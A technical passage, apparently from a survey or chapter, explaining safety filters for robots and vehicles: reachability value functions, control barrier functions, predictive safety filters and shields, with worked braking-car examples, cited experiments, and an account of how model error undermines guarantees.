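Each update multiplies the difference between any two candidate solutions by at most γ, so there is only one solution and training can converge to it. That solution is slightly wrong, because the discount mixes in the current margin and makes states where failure is unavoidable look safer than they are.

At 20 m/s, the braking car needs 25 m to stop. With a decision every 0.1 s and γ = 0.9, the discounted value classifies any gap above 11.7 m as safe. The threshold rises to 22.9 m with γ = 0.99 and to 24.8 m with γ = 0.999. Even at 0.99, a filter that uses this value would accept a gap of 24 m, from which the car will hit the wall.

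Engineers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the property that keeps training stable. Chen and colleagues avoid the trade-off by looking a random number of steps ahead and using the worst margin along the way. Separate parameters then control stability and accuracy. They used the method to predict falls and collisions of a humanoid robot, in simulation and on hardware. The method evaluates a given policy, so it shows whether that policy will fail but not whether a better one could have avoided the failure.

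To account for disturbances, researchers train a second network to choose them. *ISAACS* (2022) trains this opponent and a safety controller against each other in simulation. The test system was a race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the correct answer on a grid. According to the *ISAACS poster*, filters that relied directly on the learned value function, or on a simulated game between the two networks, could fail but rarely did.

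A learned opponent may also be weaker than the worst disturbance in D. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that *MAGICS*, a later training algorithm, converges to a local minimax solution, so neither network can improve its result by changing its strategy slightly. A very different strategy might still defeat the controller, and training does not show whether one exists.

### Filters on walking robots

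Researchers have used these methods to build filters for systems with far too many dimensions for a grid. The filter in *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game against a learned opponent before each action and blocks the action if the robot would lose. The paper applies this filter to four-legged robots with 36 state variables, and tests two of them under tugging and on terrain that the model did not include. In a hardware test in *MAGICS* (2024), a robot stayed on its feet for 25 seconds while a person tugged it with a peak force above 120 newtons. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends the approach to jumping across a 25 cm gap and landing safely, with a simulated opponent that pushes the robot's body with up to 30 newtons.

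In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for a humanoid with 29 joints. The failure set contains the states in which any part of the robot enters a protected region representing a person. Falling over does not count as failure. In simulated walking, the robot stayed out of the region in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs with the filter, compared with 80.4 percent without it. The filtered robot failed in about two runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence. When the simulator pushed the robot at the start of each run, the safety rate was 85.5 percent. Nobody knows how many of the failed runs any controller could have saved, because nobody can compute Ω* for this robot. Zhang and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee, and they report no failure statistics for the physical robot.

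Some filters accept much larger inputs. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes one that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input and prevents collisions on a small physical racing car. These numbers are observations of the car on a track, and a handful of variables would describe the car's motion, so the figure is not comparable with the quadruped's 36 state variables.

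### Checking a learned set afterwards

An engineer can test a learned safe set statistically by simulating runs from N states drawn at random from the set. If a fraction ε of the set led to unsafe runs, the chance that all N runs would be safe is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.1 percent, about 13,800 runs bring this chance down to one in a million. The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, which makes the test attractive for large systems. If some runs fail, the engineer can shrink the set by raising the threshold on V from zero to a positive value, then test again with new samples.

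Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use scenario optimisation, a related sampling method, to certify a deliberately small safe set before the robot starts. During operation, a local check recovers some of the states the certificate excluded. In drone-racing simulations, this helped the drone reach its goal safely more often.

A statistical certificate limits the fraction of bad states, but a robot does not visit states at random. A task policy that repeatedly pushes toward the boundary may spend most of its time among the few bad states that the test missed. The misplaced boundaries in the 40-variable system would have had almost no effect on such a test. The simulated runs must also include the right disturbances, and if a learned opponent supplies them, the certificate covers only the disturbances that opponent produces.

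A formal check can cover every state. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) states that training on the discounted equation does not certify safety, and describes earlier work that translates a learned value function into a mixed-integer program. A solver can prove from this program that the learned set contains no failure state and that the system can always remain inside it. In networks built from on-off units, each extra unit can double the number of cases the solver must consider, so the check is again impractical for large networks.

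### A small proof or a large approximation

Engineers can simplify the model until they can compute a safe set exactly, and use the disturbance set D to cover everything they left out. The safety proof then applies to the real machine if D is large enough, but a larger D leaves a smaller safe set. Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter without such an allowance, which treats the humanoid as a point whose velocity can change instantly. At its most cautious setting, it matched the learned filter's 99.95 percent safety rate in walking, but its task score was about 11 percent lower. Its safety rate fell to 94.8 percent at the most permissive setting.

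The alternative is to keep the full model and accept an approximate value function, tested by counting failures in simulation. An agent of the kind LeCun proposes would plan over latent states with far more than six variables, so its designers would have to rely on such an approximation unless someone finds a much smaller model that still captures the dangers.

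## Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions let a safety filter intervene earlier and more gently than one that switches policies at the edge of the safe set. A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative on the safe set, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. The filter uses only the current state and its rate of change, so it needs no planning horizon, but the engineer still has to find h.

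### The barrier condition

In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in the set of states with h ≥ 0 if and only if h never decreases on the boundary, where h = 0, provided the slope of h is not zero there. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) describes how later methods extended this rule from the boundary to the whole set.

Some barrier conditions required that the barrier function h never decrease anywhere in the safe set, which is too strict. For a car approaching a wall, h can be the margin between the gap and the stopping distance, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration. Any braking weaker than the maximum shrinks this margin, so the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

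The modern condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a rate per second (unrelated to the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning). To see why this keeps the state in the set, multiply h by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which is never negative, so

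h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

If h starts at zero or above, it stays there. If a disturbance pushes h below zero, enforcing the same inequality brings h back towards zero, as long as the controller can still satisfy it.

Ames and colleagues also state a converse result that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set with a regular boundary, then the function h that describes the set satisfies the condition for some α. The condition therefore does not rule out any safe set of this kind. The largest barrier is the safety value function.

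### The smallest change to the action

In many machines the action affects the rate of change of the state linearly. Then dh/dt = A(x) + B(x)u, where A is the rate at which h would change with no action and B is the effect of each unit of action. The filter takes the task policy's proposal u_task and solves

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times a second. With one barrier and no limits on the action, the solution can be written as a formula. The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it.

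The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where it means a term added to the cost function to keep the solution away from a forbidden region. A control barrier function instead imposes a hard constraint on the action.

For the car, dh/dt = −v + vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − γh/v).

At 20 m/s, with a gap of 35 m and a = 8 m/s², the margin h is 10 m. With γ = 1 per second, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the task policy proposes to coast, the filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. It leaves a proposal to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged.

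If the task policy always coasts at 20 m/s, the barrier filter first intervenes 45 m from the wall. The braking then rises from zero to about 6.5 m/s² and eases off as the car slowly approaches the wall. The perfect filter would intervene at about 25 m and brake at 8 m/s². A higher rate γ brings the barrier filter closer to this behaviour. It starts to act at 125 m with γ = 0.2 and at 29 m with γ = 5.

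### When the model is wrong

Suppose the filter enforces the condition on its model, but the true dh/dt can be lower than predicted by up to ε. Then dh/dt ≥ −γh − ε, which we can rewrite as

d/dt(h + ε/γ) ≥ −γ(h + ε/γ).

This is the original condition with h replaced by h + ε/γ, so the state stays in the slightly larger set h ≥ −ε/γ. This set grows with the size of the disturbance, a property that *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) calls input-to-state safety.

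The bound ε has to hold throughout the larger set. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which it does not. The system dx/dt = −x + x²u must keep x ≤ 2. Setting u = 0 is safe because x shrinks by itself. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the action when x = 2, x grows without limit, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². With the controller u = −x², the same disturbance can't push x above 2.25.

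The controller must also be able to satisfy the condition outside the original set. The braking car can't, because the condition requires more than full braking when h is below zero. Suppose the car is 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so that h = 0, and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8. The error in dh/dt is then at most 5 m/s, and with γ = 1 the lower bound on h would be −5 m. But the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so h falls to −8.3 m. A larger γ would move the bound closer to zero, but the car would still hit the wall at the same speed.

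The engineer therefore has to build in the margin beforehand. If h is based on the weakest braking in the specified range, 6 m/s², then h = d − v²/12, and the filter never relies on braking that the car may not have. Any braking above 6 m/s² remains available for recovering from other errors.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a barrier filter on a full-size truck without a trailer. They defined h as the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a safe following distance. The truck reacted to a recorded vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s. The filter kept h above zero in simulation but consistently failed to on the road. The engine and brakes responded late, and the truck's acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s².

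Alan and colleagues then tightened the condition with a term that requires extra braking. They tried nine settings, with three runs each. Five settings kept h above zero, and the worst of the others let it fall to −1.3 m. The theory guaranteed much less. For one setting, it guaranteed only that h would stay above −202.5 m, although the measured value never fell below 1 m. Making the extra term grow as h shrinks gave a more useful guarantee of −4.4 m, with a measured minimum of 0.35 m. The most cautious setting kept h above 22 m, but the truck then followed at about 50 m instead of the intended 25 m. The theorems behind these guarantees allow the action to take any value, so they don't account for the limits of the brakes.

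### Finding a valid barrier

A function can describe a sensible-looking set and still fail as a barrier. Alan and colleagues show this for an inverted pendulum whose angle θ and angular velocity ω should stay roughly within 0.25 rad and 0.5 rad/s. The function h = 1 − (θ/0.25)² − (ω/0.5)² describes an ellipse with these limits, but it fails when the pendulum is momentarily still at the largest permitted angle. Their definition strictly requires that the torque be able to make h increase there, but the torque has no immediate effect on h when ω is zero. Subtracting θω/(0.25 × 0.5) from h tilts the ellipse and makes h a valid barrier.

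Engineers can also construct a barrier from a fallback manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the machine would reach if it started the manoeuvre in state x and continued it forever. For the car, the margin is the gap and the manoeuvre is full braking. The gap is smallest when the car has stopped, which gives h = d − v²/(2a) again. This barrier respects the brakes' limits because the manoeuvre uses only the braking the car has. Most machines have no such formula, so the computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how the smallest margin changes with each state variable. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. For polynomial dynamics, they describe a sum-of-squares search for a barrier, which engineers have used for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

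### Constraints that respond late

If an engineer sets h equal to the gap d, then dh/dt = −v, and the braking doesn't appear in the condition. Braking changes the gap only by changing the speed v, so the action first appears in the second derivative of h. The same is true of most limits on a robot's position.

Exponential barrier functions deal with this by adding a condition for each derivative. For the car, the first is dh/dt + p₁h ≥ 0, which limits the speed to p₁d. The filter then treats p₁d − v as a new barrier, which braking affects directly. Ames and colleagues report simulations in which a two-legged robot uses such barriers to walk across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would make it fall. Two barriers keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it has to land on the stone.

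The method guarantees safety only if the actuators are strong enough. At the limit v = p₁d, the car has to brake at p₁v. To keep this within 8 m/s² at 20 m/s, p₁ can be at most 0.4, so the car must be at least 50 m from the wall, twice the distance it needs to stop. If the engineer chooses a larger p₁ to allow a smaller gap, the filter can require more braking than the car can produce.

### Several barriers and discrete decisions

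Two barriers can conflict even if each is valid on its own. Suppose a lorry is following the car closely, and a second barrier limits the car's braking to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s and 35 m from the wall, the first barrier requires braking of at least 4 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. To avoid both collisions, the car would have had to start braking about 67 m from the wall. The engineer needs a single barrier that accounts for both dangers, because checking each danger separately fails here, as it did for the three vehicles in the pursuit game.

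Ames and colleagues add slack to goals such as reaching a target speed, so that the program has a solution that satisfies the barrier even when the goal conflicts with it. Adding slack to one of two conflicting barriers would also produce a solution, but it would make that barrier a soft constraint.

The proof of the barrier condition assumes that the filter checks it continuously, but a computer holds each action until its next decision. Hsu and colleagues caution that a machine must also be safe between time steps. Suppose the car is 26 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so h = 1 m, and γ = 20. Coasting makes h fall at 20 m/s, the fastest rate the condition allows here. If the car coasts for the 0.1 s until the next decision, h drops to −1 m and the car can no longer avoid a crash.

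For such controllers, engineers use a discrete condition, h(next state) ≥ c·h(current state), with c between 0 and 1. With c = 0, the car must brake at about 4 m/s², as with the perfect filter, and with c = 0.9 it must brake at about 7.6 m/s². In general, this condition is no longer linear in the action, so the filter can't be solved as a fast quadratic program.

### Learning a barrier from images

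When engineers cannot write down h, they can train a neural network to represent it, for example from demonstrations. Training makes h positive in states that a careful operator visited and negative in states labelled unsafe, and penalises the network wherever the operator's action violates the barrier condition. A careful operator seldom goes near the boundary of the safe set, so the data are sparse in the region where the filter has to act.

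In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) learn a barrier function over the latent states of a world model. Their robot arm must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, and it observes the bag only through cameras. Spilling is hard to define in equations but easy to recognise, so people label the recorded images as failures or not. A classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin function, and reinforcement learning then estimates the safety value function.

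Earlier filters of this kind switch between the task policy and a safety policy. Nakamura and colleagues found that the learned value function can't simply serve as a barrier instead. A classifier's output jumps at the edge of the failure set and is almost flat elsewhere. The value function has the same shape as a result, so nearly every action scores equally well until the last moment. They therefore penalised steep slopes in the margin function during training, using the same labels as before. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest change in the margin from one time step to the next by 86 percent.

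A supporting theorem bounds the steepness of the value function by a multiple of the steepness of the margin function. A smooth margin is therefore enough for a smooth value function, though it may not be necessary. The bound holds only if the discount factor is below 1/L, where L is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the distance between two states. If L is 1.05, the discount factor must be below about 0.95, which excludes the values near 1 that an accurate safety boundary requires.

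Another problem was that reinforcement learning collects data mostly on the safety policy's own actions, but the filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half the training data from the task policy. The trained filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. Among those that satisfy the barrier condition, it selects the one closest to the task policy's proposed action. If none does, it switches to the safety policy.

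They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions on the real robot:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented the spills only by making the robot stall, while the smooth barrier turned most of the failures into successes. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The experiment's world model was a version of DINO-WM, one of the systems LeCun uses to illustrate planning, but the safety mechanism constrained single actions rather than adding a guardrail cost to whole plans.

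### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

To prove that a learned h is valid, an engineer has to show that the set h ≥ 0 contains no failure state and that, at every state in the set, some available action satisfies the condition. Testing sampled states can establish this if the samples are dense enough. Suppose the condition holds at each sample with a margin m, and this margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the condition also holds within m/L of every sample. But the samples have to cover the whole set, so the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, as it does for a grid.

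Solvers that handle all states at once work when the dynamics are simple enough. *Learning-based control under constraints* (Kanghui He, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft, studies systems whose dynamics are linear within each of several regions. One method trains a controller with penalties for violating the constraints, then uses mixed-integer programming to certify that the controller is safe. The other puts a safety filter behind the learned controller. The thesis concludes that the filter offers stronger guarantees and applies more broadly than the penalties.

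For general nonlinear systems, He learns a barrier that takes both the state and the action as inputs, so the filter needs no model when it runs. The thesis analyses how errors in the learned barrier affect safety and tightens the barrier condition to compensate, much as Alan and colleagues did for the truck. The safety guarantee then depends on a bound on the learning error. He tested the methods in simulation, on tasks such as adaptive cruise control and vehicle path planning.

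The robot with the bag of sweets has no such guarantee because, according to Nakamura and colleagues, it relies on learned latent states, learned dynamics and reinforcement learning. A proof about their barrier would cover only the latent states, so an engineer would still have to show that the network never encodes a spilling bag as a safe state.

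## Filters that verify a fallback plan

A safety filter doesn't need a maximal safe set or a barrier function if it checks before each action that the machine will still be able to reach safety afterwards. The engineer supplies a model and a small terminal set, such as the states in which a car stands still short of the wall. The filter allows an action only if it can find a route from the resulting state into the terminal set that avoids the failure set. Because the filter examines only routes that start from the machine's current state, an extra state variable makes each check somewhat slower, whereas on a grid it multiplies the work by 101.

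### Simulating one fallback policy

Osbert Bastani proposed the simplest version, model predictive shielding, in 2019. The engineer chooses a fallback policy in advance, and the shield repeats three operations at each time step:

1. It uses the model to predict the state to which the proposed action leads.
2. It simulates the fallback policy from that state for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated run reaches the terminal set without entering the failure set, the machine carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the machine carries out the fallback policy's action.

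If the model is exact, a machine that starts in a state from which the fallback policy works will stay in such states. When the check succeeds, the policy works from the next state because the shield has simulated it from there. When the check fails, the machine takes one step of a fallback run that an earlier check verified, and the rest of that run still leads to the terminal set.

When the car is 26 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, a shield with full braking as its fallback policy rejects a proposal to coast, as the perfect filter does. But the shield then brakes at 8 m/s², although 4 m/s² would be enough.

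A fixed fallback policy also limits which actions can pass. Suppose the obstacle is a parked car and the next lane is free. A car that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² moves 2 m to the side in about 0.7 s, while travelling 14 m forward. A shield whose only fallback is braking still blocks any action that would bring the car within 25 m of the obstacle at this speed.

The gameplay filter, which kept four-legged robots from falling, follows the same pattern but adds a learned opponent to the simulation. Bastani and Shuo Li (2021) handled random disturbances by sampling many simulated fallback runs, so their guarantee is probabilistic.

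### Searching for a fallback plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let an optimiser look for the way out. Their predictive safety filter solves a planning problem at each time step:

minimise ‖u(0) − u_task‖,

subject to the four conditions that define an admissible plan in model predictive control. The task appears only through the proposed action u_task. If some admissible plan begins with u_task, the machine carries it out. Otherwise the machine carries out the nearest first action that leaves a way out.

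For the car at 26 m, the solver finds a plan that brakes at about 4 m/s² for 0.1 s and then at 8 m/s² until the car stops. The car brakes at about 4 m/s², and the filter solves a new problem at the next step. An ideal filter would minimise the total change to all future actions, but as Wabersich and colleagues point out, the task policy's future proposals are usually unknown. The predictive filter therefore compares only the first action in its plan with the policy's current proposal, and uses the rest of the plan only to show that a safe fallback exists.

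The proposals can come from any learning algorithm or from a person. For example, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest a filter that overrules a student driver. They also argue that keeping a machine safe is generally easier than making it perform well, so engineers can design the filter even without a good policy for the task.

The terminal set here is more general than the one in the earlier proof of recursive feasibility. From any state in the set, a known policy must keep the machine within the permitted states forever, but the machine may leave the set while following that policy. Such a set is easier to find, but the planning problem may now have a solution at one step and none at the next.

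The filter then solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. If the model is exact, the unused part of the last verified plan solves this shorter problem, so a solution always exists. The solver can still pick a plan closer to the new proposal. If the full problem remains unsolvable, the horizon keeps shrinking until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the known policy takes over. With 30 steps of 0.1 s, the machine reaches that set after 3 s at most. The filter returns to the full horizon as soon as the full problem has a solution again.

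### Leaving room for model error

A verified plan is useful only if the machine stays close to it. Suppose the car's acceleration can differ from the planned value by up to 0.5 m/s² because of slopes, wind or worn brakes. After t seconds, its speed can be off by up to 0.5t m/s and its position by up to 0.25t² m. The car's possible positions and speeds form a widening tube around the planned trajectory. To keep the whole tube off the wall, the planner must leave a gap of at least 0.25t² m at time t. Engineers call this constraint tightening, and a controller that plans this way uses tube MPC.

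The tube stays narrower if the car corrects deviations from the plan. For example, it could brake 1 m/s² harder for every 1 m/s it is above the planned speed. The speed error then never exceeds 0.5 m/s, because at that point the correction cancels the disturbance.

| Time into the plan | Margin without correction | Margin with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 m | 0.18 m |
| 3 s | 2.25 m | 1.02 m |
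| 5 s | 6.25 m | 2.00 m |
| 10 s | 25 m | 4.50 m |

The correction can take up to 0.5 m/s² of braking, so the plan can use only 7.5 of the available 8 m/s². The planner therefore has to tighten the limits on the actions as well as the states. It also has to make the whole tube end in the terminal set. A car that should have stopped by the end of the plan may still be rolling at 0.5 m/s, so a terminal set that contains only standstill states is too small.

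Wabersich and Zeilinger choose the tube so that it contains the true trajectory with at least a stated probability. Their filter also limits how uncertain the model may be at each step of the plan, which lets the machine enter poorly known regions cautiously.

If the error is larger than the engineer assumed, the machine can leave the tube, and the last verified plan is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution, and prove that it brings the machine back towards the states where the original problem is solvable.

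### Shields computed in advance

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can check every possible future before the system starts, and the filter only has to look up whether an action is safe. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) built shields for reinforcement learning this way, using formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. The engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

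In one example, the level of a water tank, measured in whole litres, must always stay between 1 and 20. Each minute, users draw up to 1 litre, and an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres. The level therefore falls by at most 1 litre a minute with the valve closed and rises by at most 2 with it open. The specification also requires the valve to keep each new setting for three minutes. To check this, the computer adds a counter of the remaining minutes to the state. The model then has 20 levels, 2 valve settings and 3 counter values, or 120 states. This finite model is called the abstraction of the real tank.

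The computer solves a game between the controller and the users. It first removes every state in which, whatever the controller does, the next minute could violate the specification. These include levels 19 and 20 when the valve must stay open for one more minute. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, such as level 17 when the valve must stay open for two more minutes. It repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the maximal safe set Ω* of the abstraction, and the shield is a table of the actions that cannot lead out of it. When the valve is free to change, the table reads:

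| Valve now | Action | Levels at which the shield permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Keep closed | 2 to 20 |
| Closed | Open | 1 to 14 |
| Open | Keep open | 1 to 18 |
| Open | Close | 4 to 20 |

The shield forbids opening the valve at level 15 because three minutes of inflow could raise the level to 21. It can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if necessary.

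The proof covers the real tank only if the abstraction includes everything the tank can do. If users sometimes draw 2 litres, keeping the valve closed at level 2 can empty the tank. Rounding can also make the shield unsafe. If the true level is 14.6 litres and the software rounds it down to 14, the shield lets the valve open, and the tank can reach 20.6 litres and overflow. An abstract state that stands for a range of real states must therefore include every transition possible from any point in the range. Wider ranges make more outcomes possible, so the shield permits fewer actions, but narrowing them requires more abstract states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does on a grid.

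Probabilistic shields, which Nils Jansen and colleagues described in 2020, use the probability of each outcome instead of just a list of possible outcomes. For each state and action, the computer finds the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. The shield then blocks actions much riskier than the safest one available. If it permits twice the lowest risk, for instance, it accepts a risk of 0.2 percent when the safest action has a risk of 0.1 percent, and 40 percent when the safest action has a risk of 20 percent. At least one action is always allowed, but the threshold does not limit the total risk. The probabilities in the abstraction also have to be accurate. If users draw 2 litres ten times as often as the model predicts, an action may be about ten times as risky as its entry in the table.

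### Tubes from data

When the dynamics are learned, the width of the tube must also be determined from data. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) gave an early solution in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. They split the dynamics into a known physics model and an unknown error, and fit the error with a Gaussian process. For each state and action, the Gaussian process returns an estimate of the error and a standard deviation σ that grows with distance from the data. If the true error is smooth in a precise sense, then with probability at least 1 − δ it lies within βσ of the estimate for all states and actions at once, where the theory supplies the factor β.

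The tube is a chain of ellipsoids. To get from one to the next, the planner moves the ellipsoid with a linear approximation of the physics model and enlarges it to cover an error of up to

βσ + L₁r²/2 + L₂r

in each state variable. Here r is the largest distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its edge, L₁ bounds the curvature of the physics model and L₂ bounds how fast the unknown error changes. At the first step r is zero, so only βσ matters. After that, the tube's own width makes it grow faster, which favours short plans.

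Koller and colleagues also assume that the engineer has a backup controller that keeps the machine inside a small safe region despite the model's errors. A car's backup controller might hold it near the centre of its lane at low speed. The machine collects its first data in the safe region, and every later plan must lead back to it. As σ shrinks with more data, the machine can move further from the region. Koller and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated inverted pendulum. They acknowledge that a suitable region and controller are difficult to find for general systems.

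Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that error bounds built on smoothness constants like L₁ and L₂ can be prohibitively large. Their filter relies instead on the machine's ability to steer back towards its planned trajectory. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, using a little initial data from around the hanging position.

### Neural networks with a certainty condition

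Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets because standard methods invert a matrix with one row per data point. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses five neural networks instead. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the random noise around it. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, and their disagreement elsewhere measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data.

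Their filter, UPSi, adds a condition to the planning problem. For a single state variable, it requires

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance) ≥ ξ

at every step of the plan. With ξ = 0.9, the disagreement variance can be at most a ninth of the noise variance. Without such a condition, the optimiser can exploit the model's errors, because a plan through unfamiliar states may look safe only because the networks are wrong there. Inside the region that satisfies the condition, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the average prediction is correct and that the networks do not underestimate the noise. The tube then has to cover only the noise and the error of the linear approximation.

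The terminal set starts as a region where a known controller works. After each training episode, the filter enlarges the set by adding the tubes of its successful plans. The machine can return to safety from any state in these tubes because it can reach the old terminal set.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube against 100,000 simulated runs of a cart that balances a pole. The tube contained every run, although the test took the noise bound and smoothness constants as known. They then compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses the same kind of networks without a certainty condition. Each filter protected a learning algorithm in eight simulated training runs per task. The table gives the share of training steps at which the solver found no plan, the share of actions that the filter changed in evaluation, and UPSi's average solving time. The changed-action shares and solving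 times are shown as ranges across runs.

| Task (state variables) | No plan, UPSi | No plan, XMPSC | Actions changed, UPSi | Actions changed, XMPSC | Solving time, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole (4) | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone (12) | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% | 10–26 s |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC and still found a plan more often. With UPSi, the learner violated fewer constraints, especially on the last two tasks, and performed about as well as without a filter. Frequent interventions need not hurt performance, since each change may be tiny. Solving time is a bigger obstacle. The drone only had to climb half a metre while keeping its roll and pitch within 10 degrees, but the solver needed at least 10 seconds per decision on average, which is too slow to control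 a drone outside simulation.

Frauenknecht and colleagues also state that they gave up the formal guarantee in these experiments. They left out the linearisation error and the corrections that keep the tube narrow, checked certainty only along the centre of the tube, and softened the constraints. For the drone, they set the tube's width using a probability level of 40 percent. When the solver failed, the filter carried out the rest of its last plan. If that plan ran out, the filter applied the learner's action unfiltered, because the known controller might not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set. The drop in violations is therefore evidence that the certainty condition helps, but it does not test the theorem.

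### Training the filter inside the model

An engineer can avoid long solving times by training the filter in advance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns a filter by trial and error inside a learned model. In each simulated run, the filter earns one point for every step on which the state is safe and the networks agree closely enough. If either condition fails, the run ends with a penalty of 100 points, so the filter learns to treat uncertain regions as failures.

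At run time, the filter uses a network instead of searching for a plan. The network takes the current state and divides the possible actions in two with a flat boundary. If the proposed action lies on the forbidden side, the filter moves it to the nearest point on the permitted side. A barrier filter corrects actions in the same way, but it computes the boundary from h and the dynamics. The network's training includes a small penalty for forbidding more actions than necessary.

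The task policy then learns in the real environment (here simulated) with the filter in place. The new data enlarge the region where the networks agree, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Eisele and colleagues tested this on the cart and pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The walker fails if its body rises too high, and if it jumps too hard, no action in mid-air can prevent this. Averaged over ten training runs, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three other learning methods. On the cart and pole, no run had more than one failure. The learner without any safety mechanism achieved higher task scores.

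The failure counts exclude the initial data, which the method needs to build its first model. Eisele and colleagues collected these data without safety constraints, replacing every second action with a random one. The walker needed 4 million steps of initial data, equal to the number in 100 later rounds of training. Eisele and colleagues gave the other methods the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but a physical robot might fall many times before the filter is ready.

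Dyna-SAuR also has no verified plan to fall back on when the filter makes a mistake. Its safety carries over from the model to the real system only where the model is accurate. In one cart-pole training run, Eisele and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the true next states on two slices of the state space. The one-step error was below 0.01 wherever the networks agreed closely enough.

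## The model-error assumptions behind the guarantees

A filter's guarantee holds only if its model's errors stay within the bound the designer assumed. Suppose the braking car's model, learned from data, gives a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², but on a wet road the brakes deliver only 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, a perfect filter built on the learned value lets the car get within 25 m of the wall before braking fully. The car needs 33 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 25) = 10 m/s.

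The proof behind this filter correctly shows that a car whose brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² never hits the wall, but this car's brakes are weaker. More data of the same kind might not have helped. If every recorded stop was a gentle one at 3 m/s², a car with a braking limit of 6 m/s² would have produced the same data as a car with a limit of 8 m/s². The sensors don't reveal the error in time either, because the model predicts the car's speed correctly while it coasts. The first discrepancy appears 0.1 s after the filter starts to brake, when the car is travelling at 19.4 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2 m/s. By then the car is more than 8 m past the last point where it could have stopped.

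### How errors grow over a plan

In that first 0.1 s, the model is wrong by only 0.2 m/s in speed and 1 cm in position, but it is wrong by more than 8 m about the stopping distance. Let w be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The second prediction starts from a state that is already off by w, so its error can reach Lw + w. After k steps the error can reach

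w(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = w(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or kw if L is exactly 1. The table shows this limit for w = 0.01, on a scale where the permitted range of the state has width 1.

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
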